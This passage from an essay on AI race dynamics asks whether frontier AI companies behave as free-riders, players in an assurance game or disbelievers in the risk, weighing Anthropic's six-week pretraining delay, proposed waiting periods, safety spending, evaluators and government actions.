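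An endorsement requires little of a company, so a free-rider could give one as easily as a player in an assurance game. Letting in evaluators is better evidence that a company is playing an assurance game, because one that planned to race in secret would have reason to keep them out. ABC News reports that OpenAI has also committed to letting them in. But evaluators can support an agreement on pace only if they report on pace as well as on safety practices.

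Zuckerberg and Huang look more like disbelievers, though their objections don't prove that they are. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and could lose money in a slowdown, so Huang might have a reason to object even if he privately thought the danger was serious.

Amodei's offer also has a limit. He wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. One would expect this conditional restraint from a leader that is willing to use up its lead but not to fall behind.

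### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November Anthropic went further than its September promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January.

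This is the clearest case so far of an actor holding back alone, but the restraint is only partial. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the company would make up six weeks of progress at last year's pace in about three weeks.

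A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, explained why someone who fears a catastrophe might slow down but not stop. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it builds the system quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and a rival is certain to continue, that chance falls by 20 points.

The argument depends on that certainty. Let *q* be the probability that a rival builds the system anyway, and count it as a good outcome if nobody does. Stopping then gives a 1 − 0.4*q* chance of a good outcome, which is better than 80% whenever *q* is below one half. An actor that reasons this way thinks its own participation makes everyone safer, so it isn't free-riding. It is closer to Tan's actor with a "saviour premium", and more than one developer could believe that its own participation has this effect.

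### How much time restraint buys

The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, if it continues throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

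| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| **60-day wait** | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months later, for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

The pretraining delay probably gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods have a similar weakness. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

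Two or three days is a tiny part of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. If a full year would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and every day helped equally, two and a half days would cut it by about 0.07 points. That reduction is worth about $700 million to a company with $1 trillion at stake and $34 billion to a state with $50 trillion at stake. The company could easily lose more than $700 million by giving its rivals six weeks.

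However, the estimate measures only time, and Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment. If that work succeeds, the delay could reduce the risk by more than the extra time alone would. If rivals then adopted the same methods, the benefit would be larger still.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He recommends that the United States pause AI research first to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing first suits an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow down if the other does, and the fallback is for the case where China would rather race regardless.

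### What the safety budgets show

Free-riders would be expected to spend too little on safety, but there are few public figures on safety's share of research spending. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he didn't say what the fraction was. The most concrete recent number is in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), which reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work that includes alignment. This shows a change of direction, but not what share of the company works on safety.

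Even if we knew exactly what share of its budget a company spends on safety, we could not tell from that alone whether it was free-riding. In the spending model, four actors removed 98% of the original risk without an agreement and still spent less than was best for the group. A company that spends 30% of its budget on safety could therefore be free-riding, while one that spends 5% might not be if its systems are less dangerous. Anyone measuring the share would also have to decide whether to count work that makes products more reliable and would pay for itself anyway.

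Governments appear to spend less on reducing the risk than even national self-interest would justify, based on the estimates by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley. This underspending fits disbelief in the risk or short-sighted politics better than it fits free-riding between countries.

### What governments have done

The American government has supported monitoring more clearly than a slowdown. Amodei notes that the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

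Monitoring alone doesn't make anyone slow down. It could help in an assurance game, where each company needs to know what the others are doing, but it would not remove a free rider's reason to race. A company that doesn't believe in the risk might accept evaluators only to stay on good terms with the government.

Countries have shown less sign of restraint. Berkowitz found no comparable change in attitude in China, and Smith wrote in September that Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown. Amodei mentions one modest step, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The two countries' conduct so far fits both the world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, where racing is the only stable outcome, and the one they call Trust, where each country would pause if it expected the other to.

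Companies that would cooperate may also look like free-riders because the law makes some cooperation difficult. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need the government's support. According to ABC News, OpenAI has said it favours working with other frontier companies whether or not the government helps.

An assurance game is much harder to solve if the law makes it difficult for the players to agree on what they will do. So if the companies fail to agree, we can't conclude that they never wanted to. But the law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did.

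### Does restraint serve the companies?

A sceptic can explain all of this without appealing to concern about extinction. Large companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from new competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents' profits.

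Sacks's dare is a poor test of whether a company sincerely fears extinction. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company with that fear would still refuse to slow down alone, and one that slowed down might be doing it for its reputation.

Amodei's other requests count somewhat against the charge of capture. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying AI regulations should not shield companies from liability. A company that only wanted to lock in its position would probably prefer one weak national rule and protection from lawsuits. A rule can also both protect incumbents and reduce the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to trade safety for speed.

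Reputation is harder to rule out. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after the company went public. One day's rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it gives no sign that the delay was expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Embedded evaluators could check more reliably whether the pause was real.

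Amodei openly says that a good reputation benefits a company. Under his "Race to the Top" strategy, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If this works, safety is partly a joint product, and competition will supply some of it without a treaty. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter, which encourages others to race too. The reputational motive is also limited because it favors practices that recruits and customers can see and admire, and the most useful precaution may be one they never hear about.

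### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Most of what companies did in 2026 fits at least two accounts. Some things that could happen next would be more informative.

| What might happen | What it would support | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals match Anthropic's delay once evaluators confirm it** | An assurance game | Fear of regulation or of looking careless |
| **Rivals that admit the danger use the six weeks to get ahead** | A prisoner's dilemma | They think their own systems are safer |
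| **Anthropic extends the delay although rivals race and its shares fall** | Enough at stake to hold back alone | Technical problems with the new model |
| **A company that dismissed the danger slows down after new test results** | Earlier disbelief | Pressure from customers or the government |
| **Companies get a legal way to coordinate and still don't agree** | A prisoner's dilemma or disbelief | They can't verify each other's pace, or they fear China |
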